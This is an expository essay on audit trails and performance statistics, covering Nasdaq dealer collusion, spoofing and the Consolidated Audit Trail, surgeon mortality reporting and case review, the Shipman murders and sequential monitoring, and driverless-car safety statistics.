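Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, market makers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Market makers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched in unison. Volatility and trading volume are unlikely to have changed that much overnight, which makes the innocent explanations hard to believe. The published statistic had changed how dealers quoted some of the market's biggest stocks months before the regulator opened its formal inquiry.

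### How the phone tapes led to an audit trail

That regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), needed more detailed evidence because it did not regard similar pricing alone as necessarily illegal. Its staff listened to thousands of hours of recordings of traders' phone lines, took testimony and obtained each dealer's own quotes, which Christie and Schultz had not had.

According to the SEC's 1996 report, dealers who kept a gap of 75 cents or more between their own bid and ask in a stock were supposed to quote that stock only in even eighths. Among the 100 most active stocks, about two-thirds met this condition, and odd eighths made up less than 1.6% of the quotes in those stocks. The count had revealed a suspicious pattern, and the tapes and testimony showed how traders enforced it. Those who broke the rule got harassing phone calls, and some rivals refused to trade with them.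 The Justice Department alleged price-fixing in a complaint, although its investigators found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers.

Detailed evidence had also helped the dealers, because every Nasdaq quote carried a dealer's name and anyone who undercut the others was easy to identify and punish. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) later concluded that allowing anonymous quotes on Nasdaq could improve price competition and narrow spreads further. A record of each decision can therefore support misconduct if other participants can read it.

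By 1990, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran Nasdaq and was responsible for policing it, had known of facts pointing to the convention but failed to investigate properly. Market makers had too much influence over the association. It had also been lax about late trade reports, which some dealers used to hide trades from the rest of the market. As a result, the published sequence of trades was wrong.

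The SEC (1996) censured the association in its settlement order and gave it 24 months to build an audit trail, a time-ordered record of each order from receipt to execution. This audit trail became the Order Audit Trail System. The SEC did not fine the association, which committed $100 million over about five years to surveillance and enforcement. A settlement in 2000 required several options exchanges to build a similar system, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

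### Spoofing

An audit trail can expose conduct that barely shows in data on completed trades. One example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.02. A spoofer might do the following within a few seconds.

| Step | The spoofer's action | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|
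| 1 | Places a genuine order to buy 500 shares at $9.99 | None yet, because others are bidding more |
| 2 | Places a fake order to sell 20,000 shares at $10.04 | Traders expect heavy selling and lower their prices |
| 3 | Buys 500 shares at $9.99 when a seller accepts the price, then cancels the fake order | Prices recover |
| 4 | Places a genuine order to sell 500 shares at $10.03 and a fake order to buy 20,000 at $9.98 | Traders expect heavy buying and raise their prices |
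| 5 | Sells 500 shares at $10.03, then cancels the second fake order | Prices fall back |

The spoofer earns $20 and can repeat the scheme all day. Trade totals include only one purchase and one sale of 500 shares at ordinary prices, because the 40,000 shares in the fake orders never changed hands. Counting cancellations would not help much either, since honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices move. The evidence is a repeated sequence in which one trader places a large order on one side of the market, trades on the other side and then cancels the large order.

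To see that sequence, an investigator needs the cancelled orders, accurate times and a way to tell that the same person placed both orders. A spoofer can send the genuine order to one exchange and the fake one to another, through different brokers. Each exchange then records only half the scheme, and neither half looks suspicious.

Spoofing is an offence only if the trader intended from the start to cancel the order, and even a complete record does not show intent. A trader who cancels once may have changed their mind. A prosecutor's case is much stronger if the same trader cancelled hundreds of times and hardly ever let the large orders trade. The cancellation rate is again a statistic, but an investigator can calculate it only from that trader's own orders.

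### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell to almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took almost five months to publish their full reconstruction of the crash.

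Part of the difficulty was that no single record covered stock orders across all the exchanges. Each market kept its own data, and the SEC said that combining the sources was slow and prone to error. Some sources had no common field for matching their entries. Regulators could ask brokers for customers' names through a system called the electronic blue sheets, but it covered completed trades and left out cancelled orders.

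The regulators' report traced the crash to a mutual fund company that had used an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded the same contracts from his parents' house in west London. According to the US authorities, Sarao's software kept sell orders worth up to about $200 million in the market for more than two hours that day, moving them as the price moved to keep them from being filled. These orders made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders. He cancelled them shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

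E-mini futures trade on a single exchange in Chicago, which had a record of every order and had already questioned Sarao about some of his. But the regulators' investigators reportedly concentrated on completed trades, which left out the orders he had cancelled. About two years after the crash, an anonymous trader replayed the day's order data, noticed the pattern and told the futures regulator. British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

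Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, and many think he was at most a minor cause. The case is better evidence about detection than about what caused the crash. Regulators could have found the spoofing in 2010 by searching the cancelled orders for it, but they found it later, because an outsider had found it first.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record for the whole US stock and options market. The proposed rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail*, required the exchanges and the dealers' association, by then called FINRA, to develop the system together. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 as Rule 613 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. In July 2024, 14 years after the proposal, the exchanges and FINRA reported that the system was complete. It does not cover futures, so it would not have contained Sarao's orders.

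Each record in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) describes one event in the life of an order. When a broker receives, forwards, changes, cancels or executes an order, it reports what happened and when, along with the security, price, quantity and a code for the customer.

The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) describes how the system links these events in a chain. Suppose a broker labels an investor's order A17 and sends it to a second firm. The second firm labels it B52, reports that it came from A17, and sends it to an exchange. The exchange labels it X90 and reports that it came from B52. The central database can then connect the three labels and give the chain one number. Until the recent cutbacks, the database produced a provisional chain by 9 p.m. on the day after the trade. Regulators get the corrected version on the fifth day.

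The estimate in the 2016 plan was 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The number in 2024 was 154 trillion, more than ten times as many. Options quotes were a large part of the growth. The median daily number of these quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

Costs rose too, though by less. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The original estimate comes to about $3.80 per million records at the expected volume, and the 2025 budget to about $1.60 at the previous year's volume. The overrun therefore came from the number of records, since each one cost less than half as much as the SEC had expected.

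Searching so many records is also hard. A screen that wrongly flagged only one record in a billion would give investigators about 154,000 false flags a year.

### Has it caught or deterred more misconduct?

There is little public evidence on whether cross-market trading records are effective. The SEC says they help with surveillance, investigations and reconstructing events, which is plausible given how slowly it assembled the data after the flash crash. But faster investigations do not necessarily lead to more detected offences or fewer offences. In April 2026, nearly ten years after approving the plan, the SEC still listed effectiveness among the things its review would examine.

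The system's effect is hard to measure because nearly the whole market joined it, leaving no obvious comparison group like the large carriers in the study of truckers' logs. The number of prosecutions would not resolve this, because it could rise if regulators caught more offenders and fall if the system deterred them. It also depends on how many staff the SEC assigns and which offences they look for.

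Supporters of the CAT mostly point to what regulators would lose without it. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Rethinks Market Surveillance Tool Some Investors Want to Axe* reports that Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said abolishing it would make the market more opaque again. That is a reasonable argument for keeping order records, but it does not establish how much a tenfold increase in their number is worth.

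### Removing names and old data

The original plan required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics feared that hackers would steal this information or that the government would use it to watch people not suspected of anything. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, called the database a "honeypot" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC's own lapse in handling sensitive data strengthened the case for removing the identifiers.

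The SEC gave way on personal details in stages. It stopped requiring social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, then names, addresses and birth years for American individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and let the exchanges delete the personal details already in the system. The SEC expected the January changes to save $7 million to $9 million a year.

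Regulators can still see a customer's orders under a code, but must get the name elsewhere, usually through the electronic blue sheets. This seems a sensible compromise for most surveillance, because an investigator can spot spoofing without knowing who the spoofer is and request a name only if the orders look suspicious. The code matters much more than the name, since it lets investigators connect orders that one person placed through two brokers. The exchanges' company that runs the CAT has asked for comments on removing the code as well, which would make spoofing across brokers much harder to find.

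In March 2026 the SEC approved seven further changes, which the company expected to save $55 million to $73 million a year. They allow the CAT to delete data older than three years, end the daily provisional chains except when the SEC asks for them, and reduce the reprocessing of late reports. The SEC judged that the changes reasonably balanced lower costs against the system's usefulness to regulators.

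If misconduct takes more than three years to come to light, the three-year limit can leave investigators without the records of it. Under such a limit, the records of 6 May 2010 would have been available when the anonymous trader looked at them in 2012, but not when prosecutors charged Sarao in 2015, unless investigators had already made a copy. A regulator that learns of a new kind of manipulation can search only the last three years for earlier examples.

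By the time of the March order, the exchanges had already cut the 2025 budget from about $249 million to $188 million, partly by storing options quotes more cheaply and no longer linking them into chains. The first budget for 2026 was about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate.

### Who should pay for the records

Until now the exchanges and FINRA have governed the CAT, while the securities industry has paid for it under an SEC-approved rule. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that investors ultimately bear the cost, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC to Review Trade Data Collection* (2025). Brokers objected to paying for a system they did not control, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to divide the cost.

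SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, argued that the SEC should ask Congress to fund the system in full and then operate it itself. When the industry paid, the SEC could demand more data without cutting its other spending. If the money came from its own budget, the SEC would have a reason to consider whether it needs all the records.

The SEC largely accepted this argument. In August, Atkins (2026) told the exchanges in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* that investors and market participants wanted the agency to take more responsibility for running and funding the system. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to replace Rule 613 with Rule 17a-26. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as before, but directly to the SEC or a body that it chooses, and Congress would provide the money. Randall reports that the plan would remove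 more than $100 million in annual operating costs.

Iacovella's association welcomed the proposal, even though he had warned about government surveillance and the proposal would give the government direct control of the database. That risk is smaller now that the names are gone. Public funding creates a different risk, because Congress could weaken surveillance by cutting the budget, without changing any rule. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and Atkins said in August that the transfer would probably not be complete until late 2027.

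## Clinical audit by death rates and by case review

Researchers have struggled to measure the effect of the market-wide record of share orders because nearly every firm joined it. Medicine offers better comparisons. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgeons, while most other states did not. In England, doctors have read the case notes of thousands of patients who died in hospitals with known death rates.

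In a clinical audit, doctors or officials check care against a standard. They can compare the death rate of a hospital or surgeon, which is an aggregate statistic, with the rate expected for patients as ill as theirs. They can also use case review, in which experienced clinicians read the notes of individual patients who died and judge whether better care would have saved them. These notes are a per-decision record, although the people under review write most of them.

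### How New York adjusts for risk

In bypass surgery, surgeons graft a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body onto a blocked heart artery to carry blood past the blockage. New York's hospitals once differed fivefold in their death rates for this surgery, and in 1988 the state responded with a reporting system that is now the longest-running of its kind, according to New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission (2016).

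The state adjusts its death rates for risk. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004), in *Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities*, describe the method. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying from age, sex, other diseases, the condition of the heart and any earlier heart operations. The average of these chances over a surgeon's patients is the expected death rate, and then:

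risk-adjusted rate = (actual rate ÷ expected rate) × state average rate

Here is an invented example with a state average of 3%.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 with a 1% risk, 100 with a 7% risk | 200 with a 1% risk |
| Expected deaths | 8 (4%) | 2 (1%) |
| Actual deaths | 8 (4%) | 4 (2%) |
| Risk-adjusted rate | 3% | 6% |

Surgeon A has had twice as many patient deaths as Surgeon B but has half the risk-adjusted death rate. Comparing them by the adjusted rate is fair if the model estimates their patients' risks correctly.

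Surgeon B could lower the published death rate without preventing any deaths. If B records lung disease in 50 patients who barely have it, and the model raises the predicted risk for each from 1% to 3%, B's expected deaths rise from two to three and the adjusted rate falls from 6% to 4%.

Surgeon A could lower their adjusted death rate by turning away patients whose risk the model underestimates. The model uses only the risk factors on the form, whereas a surgeon can see how severe a patient's diabetes is or how frail they look. Suppose that 20 of A's high-risk patients are so frail that four of them die, although the model gives each a 7% risk. Without those 20, A would have had four deaths compared with a predicted 6.6, and an adjusted rate of 1.8%.

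The New York Times printed the first hospital death rates in December 1990. The state had not planned to name surgeons, but Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, sued for their figures and published them a year later. According to Mukamel and colleagues, the first surgeon rates ranged from 0% to 62%, with a median of 3.5%. Surgeons with very few patients probably account for much of that spread. The annual reports that began in 1992 left out anyone with fewer than 200 operations in three years. The state's expert committee may review a hospital or surgeon with a very high rate, and may ask them to stop operating temporarily.

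### Fewer deaths, but among which patients?

Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, followed New York's hospitals from 1991 to 1999. Risk-adjusted mortality fell across the state, and in the early years the gap between better and worse hospitals narrowed. Hospitals that the state flagged as significantly worse than average had an adjusted death rate of 3.8% before they were flagged. The rate dropped by about 1.2 percentage points in the following year and stayed lower for two more years. Some of this drop was probably due to chance, since a hospital is more likely to be flagged after an unusually bad period.

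Hospitals did make real changes. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, retells how one hospital investigated its own results and found that its most skilled surgeon was so heavily booked with planned operations that two colleagues with little training in adult heart surgery were doing most of the urgent, difficult ones. The hospital hired another surgeon for the planned work, gave the difficult cases to its best surgeon and asked the other two to stop doing bypasses. The death rate had prompted the inquiry, but the hospital had to check which surgeons were operating on which patients to find the cause.

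It is less clear that publication caused the statewide fall. Massachusetts published no such figures at the time, but a study that Cutler and colleagues cite found no significant difference between its fall in mortality and New York's from 1990 to 1992.

A falling death rate among people who have an operation can also hide a rising one among people who need it. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with the other states, before and after the publication of death rates, and measured how ill each patient already was by their hospital costs in the previous year.

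The study relied on a difference between bypass patients and heart attack patients. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can choose whom to accept. Heart attacks are emergencies, and nearly everyone who survives one goes to hospital, so publishing surgeons' results should not change who is in the heart attack group.

| Change in patients' previous-year hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
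|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack patients | up 8.5% | up 9.4% |
| Bypass patients | down 7.0% | up 0.1% |

The health of heart-attack patients changed by about the same amount everywhere. Bypass patients became much healthier in the two states that published death rates, while the average for the other states barely changed. Costs also fell in the neighbouring states of Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, but only by 1.6%.

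The patients harmed were those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a usual 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. Their deaths increased in one version of the analysis but not clearly in another. They were less likely to have angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery less invasively than bypass surgery, and often waited longer for treatment. Healthier patients had more bypass operations, which cost more and brought them no measurable benefit.

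Dranove and colleagues repeated their analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, and deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The policy looked like a success when they measured deaths per operation, but a failure when they followed everyone who might have needed an operation.

Surgeons' own answers support this account. In a Pennsylvania survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said the published rates had made them less willing to operate on high-risk patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the very ill. Zhang also cites a study of the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, where bypass patients from New York were sicker than those from other states after publication began.

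Cutler and colleagues, by contrast, found that flagged hospitals lost about five healthier bypass patients a month, a tenth of their usual number of bypass patients. The hospitals operated on as many high-risk patients as before, which suggests that the decline came from patients or their cardiologists avoiding bad hospitals rather than from the hospitals turning away difficult cases.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cutler's team compared hospitals within New York and removed any change that affected all of them in the same year. Their method would therefore have missed a statewide increase in surgeons' caution, which Dranove's comparison with other states would have picked up. But when Dranove's team allowed for New York and Pennsylvania already being on a different trend, the differences in treatment disappeared while the worse outcomes remained, which makes it less certain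 that avoidance caused the harm. Dranove's team also had no more than four years of data, and said that benefits might come later as poor surgeons left and others improved.

Inflated coding is harder to prove than avoidance. New York uses clinical facts specific to heart surgery, and Mukamel and colleagues rate its method among the most credible. But a rise in recorded illness can mean that patients are sicker, that staff have become more thorough or that somebody is cheating. An English study, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), suggests how much the records can change. Reviewers found chronic obstructive lung disease in 13% of patients who died in one sample of hospitals in 2009, and in 37% in another sample three or four years later. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase was real.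 A risk model that treated such records as accurate would predict many more deaths in the later years, and every hospital would look better.

### Rating the hospital or rating the surgeon

New York had published hospitals' death rates for a year before Newsday's lawsuit made surgeons' rates public, which created a natural test of granularity. Both are aggregate statistics, but they give surgeons different reasons to accept or refuse a case.

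When only the hospital has a score, everyone who works there gains if the best surgeon takes the most dangerous cases. If surgeons are scored individually, the best surgeon has a reason to refuse those cases unless she completely trusts the risk adjustment. Individual scores could also shift difficult cases toward the best surgeons, if weaker surgeons became the most anxious to pass them on.

Zhang examined 10,282 bypass operations performed between 1986 and 1993. The patients had arrived through the emergency department with a heart attack, so they had little choice of surgeon. About 31% were high-risk because they also had heart failure, an irregular heartbeat or valve disease. For each hospital, Zhang checked whether the high-risk patients got surgeons with lower published death rates than the other patients did.

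Neither the hospital reports nor the surgeon reports made a detectable difference across the whole state. But in a group of hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn, high-risk patients moved to better surgeons after the state published hospital death rates. Their surgeons' death rates fell by about 0.2 percentage points relative to those of other patients' surgeons. This gain disappeared when the state published death rates for individual surgeons.

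Zhang's explanation is competition. Manhattan had far more rival heart hospitals than anywhere else in the state, so a hospital or surgeon with a bad score could lose more patients. All the Manhattan hospitals were also teaching hospitals, where many surgeons are employees and managers can more easily tell them which cases to take, and this could also explain the results. When compared only with other teaching hospitals, Manhattan's initial improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance, but the reversal after the surgeon rates were published remained.

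This is a rare direct test of whether finer statistics are better. It suggests they aren't, but the evidence isn't strong. The effect was small, and Zhang found it in one district after finding nothing statewide. The study mainly measured which surgeon operated rather than whether patients survived, although Zhang's other work suggests that high-risk patients benefit from better matching. The problem also came from imperfect risk adjustment, since accepting a difficult patient wouldn't hurt a surgeon's score if the score fully reflected each patient's risk.

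Surgeon death rates put pressure on individuals more directly than hospital rates could. The three surgeons with the highest rates in the 1989–1991 figures were missing from the next set. Two had given up bypass surgery permanently, and the third had moved to a hospital that did few operations. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (2006) describes a similar pattern over fifteen years, in which the highest-mortality surgeons were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter.

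Few patients seem to have used the reports in this way, since the same study found that good results did not increase market share. Mukamel and colleagues did find an effect in the first year, when each additional percentage point of mortality that people could not have predicted cut a surgeon's odds of being chosen by about 6%.

### How many operations it takes to spot a bad surgeon

In June 2013, England's National Health Service (NHS) published results for individual surgeons in ten specialties. A few days later, Walker and colleagues reported in the medical journal The Lancet that most of these death rates were unlikely to reveal which surgeons performed poorly. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarises their results.

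One study asked how many operations it would take to identify a surgeon whose patients die at twice the national rate. 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes* reports that the study used the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The answer depends on how often the operation kills patients and how often the surgeon performs it. Heart surgeons do about 100 operations a year, but a typical bowel cancer surgeon does about ten. To have even a 60% chance of being identified within a year, a bowel cancer surgeon with doubled mortality would have to do about 100 operations, which is a decade of ordinary work.

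Over three years, about three-quarters of heart and hip-fracture surgeons did enough operations for a useful test, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of surgeons treating cancers of the gullet and stomach did. Using five years of results raised both cancer figures to about a third, but a dangerous surgeon would have kept operating in the meantime.

A clean record is weak evidence here too, even though deaths after cancer surgery are far more common than one in a million. Suppose 3% of patients die on average and a surgeon does 30 operations in three years. An average surgeon has a 40% chance of having no deaths, and one whose patients die at twice the average rate still has a 16% chance.

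*Value of individual surgeon performance* covered seven specialist surgeons who each did about ten cancer resections a year. The median annual death rate among their patients was zero.

Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, repeated the exercise with the NHS's published figures. They calculated the chance that a surgeon with three or five times the average mortality would fall outside the normal range.

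| Operation | Average death rate | Typical operations per surgeon in the data | Surgeon's true death rate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 3.0% | 55 | 3 times average | about 20% |
| Gullet or stomach cancer | 4.5% | 23 | 3 times average | under 20% |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% | 48 | 5 times average | under 20% |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% | 69 | 5 times average | under 20% |
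| Weight-loss surgery | 0.07% | 75 | 5 times average | under 20% |

A surgeon would have to perform 300 gullet and stomach operations, about 26 years of work at the typical rate, to give an 80% chance of detecting a doubled death rate. For thyroid and weight-loss surgery, a whole career would probably not be enough to detect even a death rate five times the usual one. The published data covered roughly 3,300 surgeon results across these operations and aortic aneurysm repair, and rated all but one acceptable. Harrison and colleagues warn against treating an acceptable rating as reliable evidence that a surgeon is safe.

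Both teams recommend reporting rare deaths by hospital or surgical team, and judging individual surgeons on more frequent events, such as complications. Judging surgeons on complications is sound, and resembles car insurers' use of hard braking in place of crashes. But pooling deaths makes one surgeon's excess harder to detect. If one of five equally busy surgeons has doubled mortality, the hospital's rate is only 20% above average. Detecting an excess a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many operations, and pooling five surgeons provides only five times as many. Hospital rates are better for finding a problem the whole team shares, such as poor intensive care, than for finding one bad surgeon.

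Behrendt and Groene's systematic review, *Mechanisms and effects of public reporting of surgeon outcomes*, found too little evidence to conclude that publishing surgeons' results on a large scale encourages them to improve. Some of the studies reviewed suggested that surgeons had begun to avoid risky patients.

### Reading the notes of patients who died

Case review avoids the small-numbers problem because reviewing a single death can reveal a missed diagnosis or a wrong dose. Its reliability depends on whether experts who read the same notes reach the same conclusion.

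Hogan and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of this kind. They selected 34 English hospital trusts (organisations that each run one or more hospitals) from across the range of death rates, and picked 100 deaths at random from each, 3,400 in all. Sixty-seven experienced doctors read the notes, drug charts and test results at trusts they had no connection to. If a reviewer thought a problem in care had contributed to a death, they graded how likely it was that good care would have prevented the death.

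The reviewers judged 123 deaths, or 3.6%, more likely than not to have been avoidable. They called only four of the 3,400 definitely avoidable.

To check how far reviewers agreed, a second doctor read 486 of the cases independently. The team measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The result was 0.45, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 0.66, which the researchers call moderate. Suppose two reviewers each judge 3.6% of deaths avoidable. They would agree on 93% of cases by chance, because both call nearly every death unavoidable, and on about 96% with a kappa of 0.45. But if one calls a particular death avoidable, the other agrees only about 47% of the time. Hogan and colleagues say that high reliability would take at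 least five reviewers per case, which they could not afford. To reduce false positives, they did have an expert discuss every death that a reviewer thought might have been avoidable.

Reviewers' standards can also change over time. Reviewers judged 5.2% of deaths avoidable in 2009 but only 3.0% in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but other changes could also have lowered the rate found by case review. The researchers had reworded the question, patients looked sicker in the notes, and orders not to resuscitate had become easier to see. Doctors may also have grown more reluctant to criticise each other.

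The study mainly aimed to find out whether hospitals with high death rates had more avoidable deaths. The government had requested it after an official review in 2013 chose 14 trusts for investigation because of their mortality ratios. A ratio of 100 means that a hospital had as many deaths as expected for its patients, and 110 means that it had 10% more. A ten-point increase was associated with only 0.3 percentage points more avoidable deaths, a difference that could have been due to chance.

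Avoidable deaths are too small a share of all deaths to affect these ratios much. If the number of avoidable deaths doubled at a typical hospital, where they make up 3.6% of all deaths, its ratio would rise only from 100 to about 104. A change in how doctors record patients' other illnesses could easily hide that rise, as could a local hospice that takes in patients who would otherwise have died in hospital.

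The study does not quite rule out a useful link. Hogan and colleagues had decided beforehand that an increase of 0.5 points would matter clinically, and their results are compatible with an increase of up to 0.7. Imperfect agreement between reviewers, as measured by kappa, also makes any real link harder to detect with 100 deaths per trust. Still, anyone choosing a hospital by its overall mortality ratio would learn very little about how many of its deaths were avoidable.

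Case review can find more when it focuses on a group with a known risk. In Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, reviewers studied deaths among patients taking clozapine, an antipsychotic drug, and classed about half as unexpected and potentially preventable. *Causes of death and mortality patterns in clozapine-treated patients* extends this work to 17 years of deaths, up to the end of 2025. This percentage is not comparable with the percentage of deaths judged "more likely than not avoidable", because "potentially preventable" is a much looser test. The two percentages still show how much the result of a case review depends on the question reviewers are asked.

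### Harold Shipman

Reviewers also depend on honest notes. Harold Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester. The Shipman Inquiry, led by the judge Dame Janet Smith, found that he had killed at least 215 of his patients over 24 years. Prosecutors at his trial said he used lethal doses of morphine or diamorphine.

Many of Shipman's victims were elderly, and he wrote both their medical notes and their death certificates. He could record a plausible illness and then certify that the patient had died of it, so a reader reviewing one case at a time would see an old person dying of natural causes. After his conviction, auditors found the pattern by comparing many deaths and several kinds of document. His patients' deaths clustered at particular times of day, unlike those at neighbouring practices, and the causes he certified often did not fit the patients' histories or the circumstances of their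 deaths.

In early 1998 another doctor, Reynolds, raised concerns about Shipman, and the police investigated. The detective in charge decided the concerns had no substance and closed the case on 17 April. Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest, according to the Shipman Inquiry's second report.

A count of deaths might have exposed Shipman earlier. *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, published in Plus, reports that in the early 1990s he had about ten more deaths a year than expected, or 1.7 standard deviations above normal. About one innocent doctor in 22 would exceed that level by chance in any given year, so a single year's figure could not justify an investigation. But the same excess four years in a row would be 3.4 standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times.

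Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, studied a test that accumulates evidence to compare two hypotheses, for instance that a doctor's patients die at the expected rate and that they die at twice that rate. Each year, the standard formula for counts adds O × ln(2) − E to a running score, where O is the actual number of deaths that year and E is the expected number. The score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the deaths are under the second hypothesis. An investigator sets a threshold in advance, such as ln(99), or about 4.6, which the score reaches when the deaths are 99 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the expected one.

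For a doctor with ten expected deaths a year, a year with ten deaths lowers the score by about 3.1, and a year with 20 raises it by about 3.9. If the score starts at zero, two consecutive years with 20 deaths set off the alarm. In a common variant, the cumulative sum chart, the score cannot fall below zero. Without that rule, ten ordinary years could leave a doctor with a score so negative that he or she could then commit many murders before the alarm went off.

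Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied their test to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. It would have raised an alarm in 1985, 13 years before his arrest, or in 1997, one year before it, depending on the data source and the death rate used for comparison. The choice of comparison rate, a form of risk adjustment, made a difference of 12 years. The researchers also knew who the murderer was, whereas a real monitoring system would have had to search among thousands of doctors.

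Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the murders of babies at an English hospital, describes a test closer to that situation. Analysts applied a monitoring system to the death rates of 1,009 general practitioners, and 12 set off an alarm between 1993 and 1999. Eleven worked in areas with unusually many care homes for the elderly, which explained their extra deaths. The twelfth was Shipman, and the analysts could find no such explanation for his. The alarm would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. It would have narrowed the search from about a thousand doctors to a dozen, few enough to investigate individually, though it could not have shown that Shipman was a murderer.

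The NHS already uses this approach for hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system at Imperial College London that has applied cumulative sum charts to 122 diagnoses and procedures every month since 2007. Its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries later found severe failings in emergency care. A chart for a single diagnosis can show a problem that is not visible in a hospital's overall mortality ratio. The same check is no longer practical for individual family doctors, because since 2004 British patients have registered with a practice rather than a particular doctor.

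Shipman could not control his practice computer's automatic log, which recorded when he made each entry, whatever date he gave it. Winifred Mellor, aged 73, who died on 11 May 1998, was one of the three patients he killed after the police closed their first investigation. Her notes included an entry about chest pains, dated ten months before her death, which would have made a death from heart disease seem natural. Herbert (1999), in *Shipman \`altered file after killing'*, reports a detective's trial testimony that Shipman had made the entry on the day she died, hours before he claimed to have found her body.

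The notes misled anyone who trusted them, but the time log made the false entry evidence against Shipman. The Inquiry wanted more of these automatic records, such as the time at which a pharmacy dispensed a controlled drug. Digital Health's *ETP might have blocked Shipman, inquiry says* quotes its view that they would have been "invaluable in the investigation of Shipman's offences". The distinction between self-written notes and automatic records also matters for AI agents that write part of their own record.

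## Driverless taxis under crash statistics and crash reports

A driverless taxi is an AI agent that carries passengers on public roads. Its cameras, radar and laser sensors record every trip, so the company running it has a much fuller record than a trucker's log or a doctor's notes. Outsiders get only the crash rates that the company chooses to publish and, in the United States, a short report on each qualifying crash.

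### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and about 1.09 people died for every 100 million of those miles. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than this if it drove the following distance without a death:

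−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles, the distance it would have to drive without a death to show that it matched the human death rate. Showing that its death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that it matched the human injury rate.

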